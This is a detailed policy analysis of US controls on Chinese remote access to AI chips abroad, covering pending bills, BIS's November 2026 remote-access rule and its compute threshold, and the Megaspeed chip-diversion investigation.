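### The same training job on two kinds of service

If a developer in Shanghai trained a model on 4,000 H100s in Malaysia for 60 days at half of peak speed, the run would take about 10²⁵ operations.

If the developer rents bare machines, it installs the operating system and training software itself, decides which chips do what, and replaces a machine when one fails. This is IaaS, which BIS could restrict under either bill.

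The developer might instead use a managed training platform, where it uploads its data and model code and specifies 4,000 chips. The provider's software then starts the job, moves work away from failed machines and saves the parameters. Because the provider controls the operating system, this is platform as a service under the standard US government definitions, which the Senate bill adopts. BIS could restrict it under the House bill but not under the Senate bill.

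Training a model on a managed platform takes the same chips and number of operations as training it on infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and produces the same parameters. If anything, the managed platform is easier for the developer, which needs fewer engineers to keep the cluster running. A cloud company that wanted to keep its Chinese customers could add management software to its machines and argue that it no longer sold IaaS.

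IAPS recommends closing this gap by extending the Senate bill to platforms, including any managed service on which customers can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. This seems the right fix, and it leaves ordinary office software outside the bill. BIS's 2024 proposal addressed part of the problem by counting "managed" services as IaaS if the customer still controlled the operating system. That definition would also have excluded the training platform in the example.

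The House bill also appears to cover software as a service, in which the customer uses a finished program. A developer in Shanghai that queries an American AI model is using roughly this kind of service. BIS could then decide who may use American models, which would in effect reverse its 2014 opinion.

The government has already tried to control access to models without such a law. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. IAPS notes that the letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence and did not make clear whether answering a foreigner's queries counted as an export. Anthropic apparently assumed that it did and shut off access to the models. If Congress includes software as a service in the law, IAPS sees an opportunity for Congress to specify what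 BIS may and may not do about models.

### The defense bill

By November 2026 the Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act. Nvidia nevertheless warned its chip buyers that it and they could face legal action under the bill, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. BIS issued its remote access rule that month under existing law, though lawyers dispute whether it had the authority. The House bill would let BIS license the chip rental itself, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

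Supporters had meanwhile turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. Lawler had offered the House text as an amendment to it in June. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the push to include chip controls was strengthened in November by a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's alleged relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

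On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include three chip bills in the final defense package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* identifies them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would mainly block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, but it also includes provisions, backed by McCormick, to prevent Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three bills.

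Both chambers still had to pass the package, and negotiators had not released its text by December 4. If the final package omits the provisions, the separate House and Senate bills will expire with this Congress in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If it includes the provisions, their effect will depend largely on how they define a cloud service. McCormick's bill covers only IaaS, and under that definition the Shanghai developer could avoid the restrictions by moving its training job to a managed platform.

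## The US remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip rentals without waiting for Congress. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies during the comment period, which runs until January 19, 2027.

BIS issued the rule but apparently did not want to be seen as its author. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and that it was acting at their direction. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. BIS nevertheless interprets the rule and decides the license applications.

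The rule uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. An "SI model" is any AI model, however limited its abilities, and the chips are the ones BIS already controlled.

### How a tenant can make a chip sale illegal

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It requires a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center in any foreign country if the sender has "knowledge" that they will be used to give covered companies access to more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). None of the usual license exceptions is available. BIS reviews applications case by case and has not said which factors it considers.

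Suppose a Taiwanese server maker gets an order for 50 racks from a cloud company in Germany. Before November 2026, the server maker mainly had to check that the buyer was not headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Since then, it has also had to find out who will rent the racks.

A seller cannot claim ignorance because it didn't ask, since "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Under a note to section 744.24, BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, the seller presumptively has knowledge, according to National Law Review. It then has to resolve the doubt before shipping. A cloud company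 that used to protect its tenants with a confidentiality clause, as Datasection did in Japan, may now be unable to get the chips because of that clause.

The note's questions about ownership and control go beyond the license trigger, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. But if a seller learns that a company with a genuine Singapore headquarters has a large Chinese shareholder, it still has to guess whether BIS would treat the company as covered.

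BIS also wants sellers to look beyond the data center's immediate customer. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble that access "for" a covered company includes cases where another customer trains models for that company or provides models to it. This plainly covers a Malaysian front company that trains a model and sends the parameters to Beijing. Read literally, it might also cover a French AI developer that rents chips in Singapore and sells ByteDance access to its chatbot. It is unclear whether all of the developer's chips would then count toward the threshold or only those that serve ByteDance.

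The threshold applies to "linked data centers" as well as to single ones, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a rental between buildings that work together. Linked data centers are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough to connect them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. The threshold would apparently apply separately to two unconnected sites owned by different companies. A Chinese company could then rent 700 H100s at each without triggering the rule, although it would struggle to use them together for one training run.

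BIS also narrowed the exclusion that normally keeps foreign-made products with only a small share of US content outside the EAR. A company that knows about the prohibited use can no longer rely on it for these chips.

### Chips that are already in place

A chip can become subject to the new requirement years after its delivery. If a data center in Thailand begins renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company in 2028, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Thailand, which requires a license. This applies to whoever owns or operates the machines, even if they had no part in importing them. Companies that ship chips without a license must tell the recipients about this restriction. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises suppliers to consider whether they can detect such changes after delivery, which would be new work for most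 server makers.

Data centers that were already renting above the threshold to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", so the stated threat is to their supply of new chips. That is a serious threat to a company that expands every year, but a weaker one to a company that has all the chips it wants and is still collecting rent on a five-year lease.

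BIS can also act against a particular company without rewriting the rule. It can inform the company that it needs a license for specified items because of the risk that they will end up in a restricted data center.

### What 12 million TPP can train

Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second on 16-bit numbers. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them cross the threshold. At 40% utilization for 90 days, they perform

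7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The number of chips is smaller for newer models. The figures for chips and TPP below are National Law Review's.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to cross the threshold | 16-bit operations per second | Operations in 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
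| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The B300 differs because only a chip's highest-rated mode counts. It is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, and its rating of 54,000 corresponds to 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. But it is only about as fast as the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so a customer with B300s reaches the threshold with a third less computing power for ordinary 16-bit training than one with B200s. Developers who train partly with 8-bit numbers can perform more operations on any of these clusters, up to twice as many on H100s.

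A standard approximation allows these totals to be compared with actual models. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2 give 3.0 × 10²⁴. For the newest Chinese models, the only basis for a calculation is UnemploymentLabs' rough estimate of the clusters used to train them. If 3,000 to 4,300 Blackwells ran for two to three months at 40% utilization, they performed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

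| Model | Operations | Time needed on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), very rough | 1.4 to 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

So BIS set the threshold far below what a frontier developer needs. A cluster that just crosses it could reproduce a good Chinese model of 2024 in a few months but would be useless for competing with the American models of 2026. Every rental whose size journalists have reported is well above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. Even the roughly 300 servers that the engineers with the hard drives used in Malaysia would come to about three times the threshold if they held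 H100s.

The threshold does not limit how long a company can rent the chips, however. A company that rents 750 H100s, just under the threshold, can keep them for a year and perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. This gap is minor because the frontier will have advanced by then, but it still allows the training of smaller models and a good deal of research.

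The low threshold also brings in companies not usually thought of as AI developers. The rule covers a Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary that rents 800 H100s to develop driver assistance, just as it covers Moonshot. In May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for several thousand H100s. The limit for the small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule was also more than twice the new threshold.

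### The exemption for recommendation systems

Covered companies can still rent any amount of compute for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. TikTok's video feed is an example. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and someone must report the arrangement to BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that systems that include generative models do not qualify.

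The exemption could matter a great deal because of DayOne's largest customer, the company with the short-video platform, which The Information identified as ByteDance. That customer provided 69.4% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to DayOne's October 2026 prospectus for a New York stock listing, as reported in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026). By September, ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses, according to *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026).

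That much power could run several hundred thousand AI chips, and "video and e-commerce" sounds a lot like the exemption. Chris McGuire, an export control analyst, said on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading would create a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through."

But the revenue figure is a poor guide to how much would qualify. DayOne rents out floor space, power and cooling, and its customers install the servers. Its revenue from ByteDance therefore includes rent for housing ordinary servers that store and stream video, and does not show how many AI chips are in the buildings. ByteDance also uses AI to edit videos, write product descriptions and answer shoppers' questions. These uses all involve generating content, so they fail the test even when they support a shop or a video app.

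The word "exclusively" should in principle keep ByteDance from using the same cluster to recommend videos and to train its Doubao models. But the same chips can do both, and a provider of bare machines would not normally notice if ByteDance switched from one to the other.

ByteDance could also use the exemption to gain computing power for Doubao while complying with the rule. It could run as much of its recommendation work as possible on rented Nvidia chips abroad and train models on the chips this frees in China. Data laws and the distance to users in China limit how much work it could move this way, but TikTok's users are already outside China.

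### The license for five countries

BIS separately requires a license for advanced AI chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. A Malaysian university that wants H100s for weather forecasting needs a license even if it has never had a Chinese customer. BIS says chips in these countries are at higher risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. When reviewing applications, BIS considers national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

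Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report. Each report has to identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the model, quantity and TPP of the chips. Microsoft can therefore expand in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. But American companies have no exemption under section 744.24, so if Oracle wants to rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia to Tencent, the chips need a license because of Tencent.

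If a government tolerates evasion, BIS also threatens import restrictions, stricter treatment under the export rules, and Entity List designations for the companies involved. This gives the Malaysian authorities a reason to ask questions about data centers in Johor, even though no Malaysian law forbids the rentals.

Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved parties. BIS's summary of the rule and most law firms name only the five countries. The discrepancy may be smaller than it looks, because the Emirates already needed a license for these chips. If Holland & Knight is right, the provision probably makes some sales to the Emirates easier.

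The rule also affects chips designed in China and made abroad. BIS reduced the number of ways a foreign foundry can show that such a chip falls outside the controls. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. This came at a bad time for ByteDance, which was turning to chips of its own design.

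### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale says that BIS apparently thought it needed a new law, and that it is unclear whether the existing one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, supports every part of the rule.

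An agency can ask Congress for clearer powers without admitting that it has none. BIS also regulates the chip according to its use, as it has done with other goods for decades, rather than regulating the rental directly. How convincing that is depends on the situation.

When a server maker ships new racks to Malaysia, it is exporting them, so BIS has clear authority to ask what they are for. Its authority is less certain when a Malaysian company bought the racks lawfully in 2025 and takes on a Chinese tenant in 2027, because the racks don't move and the owner stays the same. BIS relies on the EAR's definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change in an item's end use. It then has to argue that running a Chinese customer's program is a different end use from running anyone else's.

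A rental that began before the rule and continues after it is even harder to fit into that framework, because there is no export and no change of use. WilmerHale points out that BIS requires a license for these rentals within 90 days without identifying the prohibition that the license would lift. BIS needs no new legal theory to refuse a provider a license for its next order, which may be why it threatens providers with future export restrictions instead of fines.

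A company would have difficulty challenging the rule in court, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. It could still argue that BIS had gone beyond what Congress authorized, but few companies that depend on Nvidia chips would want to bring the case.

### Whether the rentals were illegal all along

In the preamble, BIS also claims that many of the earlier rentals already needed a license. It bases this claim on the words "for an entity" in the 2023 headquarters test. BIS now interprets these words to include chips that a covered company bought indirectly, as well as chips in a data center where the company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with "greater than 50 percent of total compute." BIS tells companies that violated this requirement to report themselves.

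This test and the new one can give different results, so a cautious provider has to check both. A small site that rents all of its 500 H100s to a Chinese company is over the 50% threshold but below the 12 million TPP threshold. A large site that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to the same company is over 12 million TPP, but has rented out only 10% of its chips.

On BIS's reading, Indosat's racks for INF Tech probably needed a license, since Indosat ordered them after finding the tenant. The cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance probably would need one too. Datasection's chips near Osaka may have needed one, depending on how large the "significant portion" for its unnamed customer was.

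Lawyers are mostly skeptical of the claim that the ban had existed unnoticed for three years. National Law Review mocks it, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from the advisory opinions that, before this rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from providing remote access to places where the chips themselves could not be sent.

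BIS's conduct also counts against the view that majority rentals had been illegal since 2023. Newspapers had been reporting on the rentals for about a year when BIS restated the 2023 requirement in May 2026, but its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not mention them. In it, BIS assured bona fide data center operators that, "until further notice," they did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance. If BIS believed the rentals were already illegal, this was an obvious occasion to say so. BIS can answer that its assurance covered only operators "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR", a phrase that leaves open which activities were consistent.

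BIS's reading is most plausible for racks bought with a Chinese tenant already waiting. The words "for an entity" give much less support to the 50% line. BIS would probably have the most trouble punishing a company that bought its chips before it had customers, rented them to anyone who asked and relied on the advisory opinions. Even so, a provider that faces a possible penalty for past rentals has a good reason to cooperate on current ones.

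### Data centers inside the United States

A Chinese company can apparently still rent any number of chips in a data center in Virginia. Section 744.24 restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and delivering a chip to a data center in Virginia is none of these. National Law Review points out that BIS refers throughout to foreign data centers.

The result is odd, because the US government has far more power over a data center in Virginia than over one in Johor. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point, but a clarification may not be enough, since the whole rule depends on an export and chips in a US data center have not been exported. BIS could return to the identity checks it proposed in 2024, though those would only reveal who the tenants were. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would solve the problem more directly, because it does not depend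 on an export.

In the meantime, American cloud companies may not want the business. Officials' concerns apparently led Oracle to give up its lease to Tencent in Southeast Asia, and officials would probably raise similar concerns with a company that rented Tencent the same chips in the United States. Smaller providers with fewer government contracts would have less to lose by taking the business, as would a reseller that did not know who its customer was.

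### The first weeks

Nvidia had already begun limiting Chinese tenants by early November by requiring cloud customers to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese companies. Its sales departments and regional offices told customers about the worldwide condition orally, without issuing an official document, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026).

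Reports disagree about what the 51% measures. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes it as a share of revenue, while CNBC describes it as a share of a provider's chips. The two can differ considerably if a provider's Chinese tenants pay more than its other tenants. A 49% ceiling for Chinese tenants is also just below the 50% test that BIS announced two weeks later. Nvidia may have known about the test in advance, or its lawyers may have read the 2023 rule the same way BIS did.

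After BIS announced the rule, sellers of Nvidia chips became much stricter. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that they told neoclouds, the specialized companies that rent out AI chips, to drop all their Chinese customers if they wanted more hardware. The rule permits rentals below the threshold, rentals for recommendation systems and anything that BIS licenses. But refusing all Chinese tenants is simpler, because a seller who accepts some has to check how many chips each one uses and what for, and takes the blame if the answers are false. Some sellers were already looking for other buyers for chips they had intended for data centers with Chinese tenants.

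Nvidia was also behind the halt in Dell's and Supermicro's shipments to Southeast Asia and would not allow the orders to go out, according to three people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a *Financial Times* report. They did not know whether the halt was temporary. The four countries affected are among the five that now need a license whatever the chips are for, which probably explains why buyers without Chinese customers lost their deliveries too. Nvidia has a lot at stake in the region. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion in revenue in 2025, although that includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

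ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because a week after BIS announced it, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. But the *Financial Times*'s sources saw little sign that Nvidia would hesitate to carry it out. For now, Nvidia is doing much of BIS's enforcement by being cautious, since a provider that cannot get servers has no new computing power to rent out.

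Providers that want to follow the rule have had trouble finding out how. An executive at one cloud company told the *Financial Times* that nobody knew how to apply for the license "while the 90-day clock is ticking." The newspaper described the license as something providers obtain by proving that they have no restricted customers. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* is closer to the rule's text in saying that providers need the license if they have such customers and want to keep them. Morrison Foerster says it is unclear how the deadline applies to providers that rely on the exemption for recommendation systems.

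BIS expects only about a hundred additional applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, which also finds that the agency has become much slower at processing licenses. Some providers could therefore miss the February 17 deadline for having a license, because a pending application does not count.

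## The Megaspeed case and enforcement against intermediaries

A license requirement for Chinese tenants does little if a cloud company can hide who its tenants are, who controls it or where its chips have gone. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese customers and, according to ChinaTalk, bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by mid-November.

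### A gaming company's offshoot

Megaspeed was the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) recounts that 7Road split it off in 2023. Had it remained a subsidiary of a Chinese company, Megaspeed would have needed a license to buy restricted chips. On paper, it now belongs to James Tan, a Singaporean director, through a Singapore shell company. Tan lives in Shanghai, according to business records and his social media account.

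Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia equipment, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. The equipment went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, including two technology parks in Johor.

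Reporters who visited the offices found little sign of a business that size. Speedmatrix's address on the shipping records was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. In Singapore they found two employees. One, a human resources manager, said most of the clients were Chinese and most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited.

Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that it had no Chinese shareholders. In October 2025 a spokesman said that Nvidia staff had visited that week, found no evidence of diversion and seen "a small commercial cloud". Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* quotes Megaspeed's defense that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia all found no violations.

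### The contracts with Alibaba

In December 2026 Reuters described internal Megaspeed records covering 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that this total overstates the business because it includes loans, refundable deposits and amendments to existing contracts. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the machines or whether anyone obtained the necessary licenses.

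The most frequent customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One entry lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, or about $3.4 million each. A few months later, Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered 249 units of Nvidia's GB300 hardware for $804 million, or $3.2 million each before extra components. At those prices, the units must be whole racks. Alibaba's deposit would then have covered most or all of the cost of the 615 systems, which may explain how a company as small as Megaspeed could afford billions of dollars of chips.

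Some of the purchases also match Alibaba's contracts exactly. One Alibaba contract covers 2,248 computing modules, and Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips. Another contract adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), which equals the capacity of 249 GB300 racks at about 180 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic each.

If these entries describe real transactions, Megaspeed was apparently buying specific machines to fill specific Alibaba contracts. That is close to the case where BIS's reading of the 2023 headquarters test is most plausible, since the chips were arguably "for an entity" based in China even though Megaspeed owned them. But the records do not show hardware reaching China, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia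 deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

### Boxes in Johor and servers in Shanghai

The suspicion of diversion goes back to September 2024, when a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment there was still in its boxes. A smuggler could ship boxed machines elsewhere after an inspection, but a company that is expanding quickly also has boxed machines waiting for power and floor space. Officials had no conclusive evidence that any chips had gone to China.

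Nvidia later could not locate about 50,000 of the processors that Megaspeed had imported, which is stronger evidence. The missing chips could still have been in China, in a warehouse or in a data center that nobody had counted. On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory. It did not disclose how many chips it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

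Reporters have found servers with restricted Nvidia chips in China at companies with ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, and her family. Zhao, Wee and colleagues, in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, used filings in which Chinese companies had pledged servers as security for loans. The filings did not name Nvidia, but they listed serial numbers, so the reporters looked these up on the server makers' websites. They identified nearly 400 servers, most with H100 or H200 chips and 28 with Blackwells. Most of the warranties on Gigabyte's H100 and H200 servers had begun before the US government licensed any H200s for China.

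These servers would account for only about 6% of Megaspeed's missing chips, since 400 servers with eight chips each hold 3,200. The only original buyer that reporters have named is Aperia, another Singapore cloud company, to which Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers at a Shanghai data center. Dell cut Aperia off in February 2025 on suspicion of diversion. Megaspeed featured the Shanghai site in a 2024 presentation to investors, which makes the connection worth investigating but does not show that Megaspeed supplied the machines or that Alice Huang arranged the shipments.

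### Telling rental, diversion and hidden ownership apart

A company can rent out some of its chips lawfully while smuggling others and concealing who controls it. The lawful business helps to hide the rest. If a cloud company has a real contract for 600 servers, its order for 1,000 attracts less attention than the same order from a shell company with no customers.

| Possible conduct | US legal position | Records that would settle it | Public evidence on Megaspeed |
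|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad to Chinese customers | Commonly treated as lawful before November 2026 | Customer contracts and usage logs | Contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary |
| Buying chips on a Chinese company's behalf | Arguably needed a license from October 2023 | Chip orders, compared with the customer's contracts and payments | Matching quantities, but no proof of delivery |
| Moving restricted chips to China | Illegal without a license | Serial numbers delivered, compared with those in the racks, and customs records | About 50,000 chips not accounted for |
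| Concealing a Chinese parent or headquarters | Purchases needed a license if the true parent or headquarters was in China | Share registers, bank records and messages showing who gave instructions | Shell owner, directors living in China |

Company registers don't reliably show who controls a company. Megaspeed's filings show Alice Huang leaving the post of managing director in November 2023, after eight months. Yet the Department of Justice (2026) describes her as the chief executive whom investigators interviewed in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. Anyone who relied on the register would have been wrong for over a year and a half about who ran the company. Showing whether a Chinese company also controlled Megaspeed would take bank records and internal messages, which investigators can usually get only with help from the country where a company is based.

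### Two years from inspection to blacklist

According to the official account, the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. It later asked Commerce to pause its own investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

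Megaspeed kept trying to buy chips after Nvidia listed it. The order for 249 GB300 racks dates from July 2025, a month after the listing, and went through a server maker instead of Nvidia. It is not known whether the order was filled. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the listing and asks whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from a partisan conservative site, reports that the government has not answered. Customs data suggest otherwise about the purchases, since Megaspeed's deliveries of advanced chips stopped by late July. When *The New York Times* asked about this in October, Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months but did not explain why.

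The delay became a public dispute in November 2026. On November 13, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that Commerce "has the pen". Global News reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

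Trump's explanation fits what BIS was doing elsewhere. It had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The criminal inquiry is a less convincing reason for the delay, because Megaspeed had known about it since at least June 2025 and a listing would not have tipped it off. A listing also does not require proof of a crime. BIS acted on a "significant risk" of diversion, according to the notice quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

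BIS listed Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on November 23, ten days after Bessent complained and on the day Nvidia reinstated Huang. The companies now need a license for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse. McGuire argues that the listing barely affects Nvidia chips because BIS left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the chips that matter most, though weaker hardware made abroad may escape the restrictions. The listing does not disable the machines Megaspeed already has, but it makes spare parts harder to get.

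### Aivres, the supplier in California

Many of Megaspeed's machines came from Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US government blacklisted the parent group in March 2023, and soon afterwards a sign for Aivres replaced Inspur's outside the Silicon Valley office. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Blackwell chips, according to *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a *New York Times* investigation carried by *The Indian Express*. Aivres also sold to Indosat, which rented to INF Tech, and to Aolani, which planned to serve ByteDance.

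Aivres could buy from Nvidia because it is a California company and BIS has never listed it. A sale from one American company to another is not an export, so the license requirement for companies with Chinese parents does not apply to that purchase. When Aivres ships the machines to Malaysia, the customer is a Malaysian or Singaporean company. Each sale can therefore be lawful even though a blacklisted Chinese group has a stake in Aivres and a Chinese developer uses the chips.

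In March 2025, BIS tried to cover more of the group by listing six Inspur subsidiaries, as Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reported, but it left out Aivres. The broader rule on affiliates of listed companies is suspended until January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Even if the rule were in force, it would probably not cover Aivres, because Inspur reportedly owns only one-third of Aivres's parent. Nvidia listed Aivres as an "elite" partner for years, but in December 2026 it told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

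The trade records also describe a separate route that does end in China. Inspur companies sent technology to a Malaysian electronics manufacturer, which has been shipping expensive, unlabeled servers to Maginfra, the company that has an empty office and that BIS approved to buy H200s. Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. More than 1,500 of them had prices typical of high-end AI machines, though the records do not identify the chips. Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper, but it is on the same street as Inspur's headquarters, and many of its patents come from inventors who have worked for Inspur.

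### How much BIS can handle

The Megaspeed inquiry began while BIS was still processing licenses fairly quickly. In fiscal year 2023 it received 37,943 applications, processed them in 38 days on average and denied 2%, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The agency had lost experts and other staff through buyouts, resignations and dismissals. A spokesperson said the agency would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised grave security questions.

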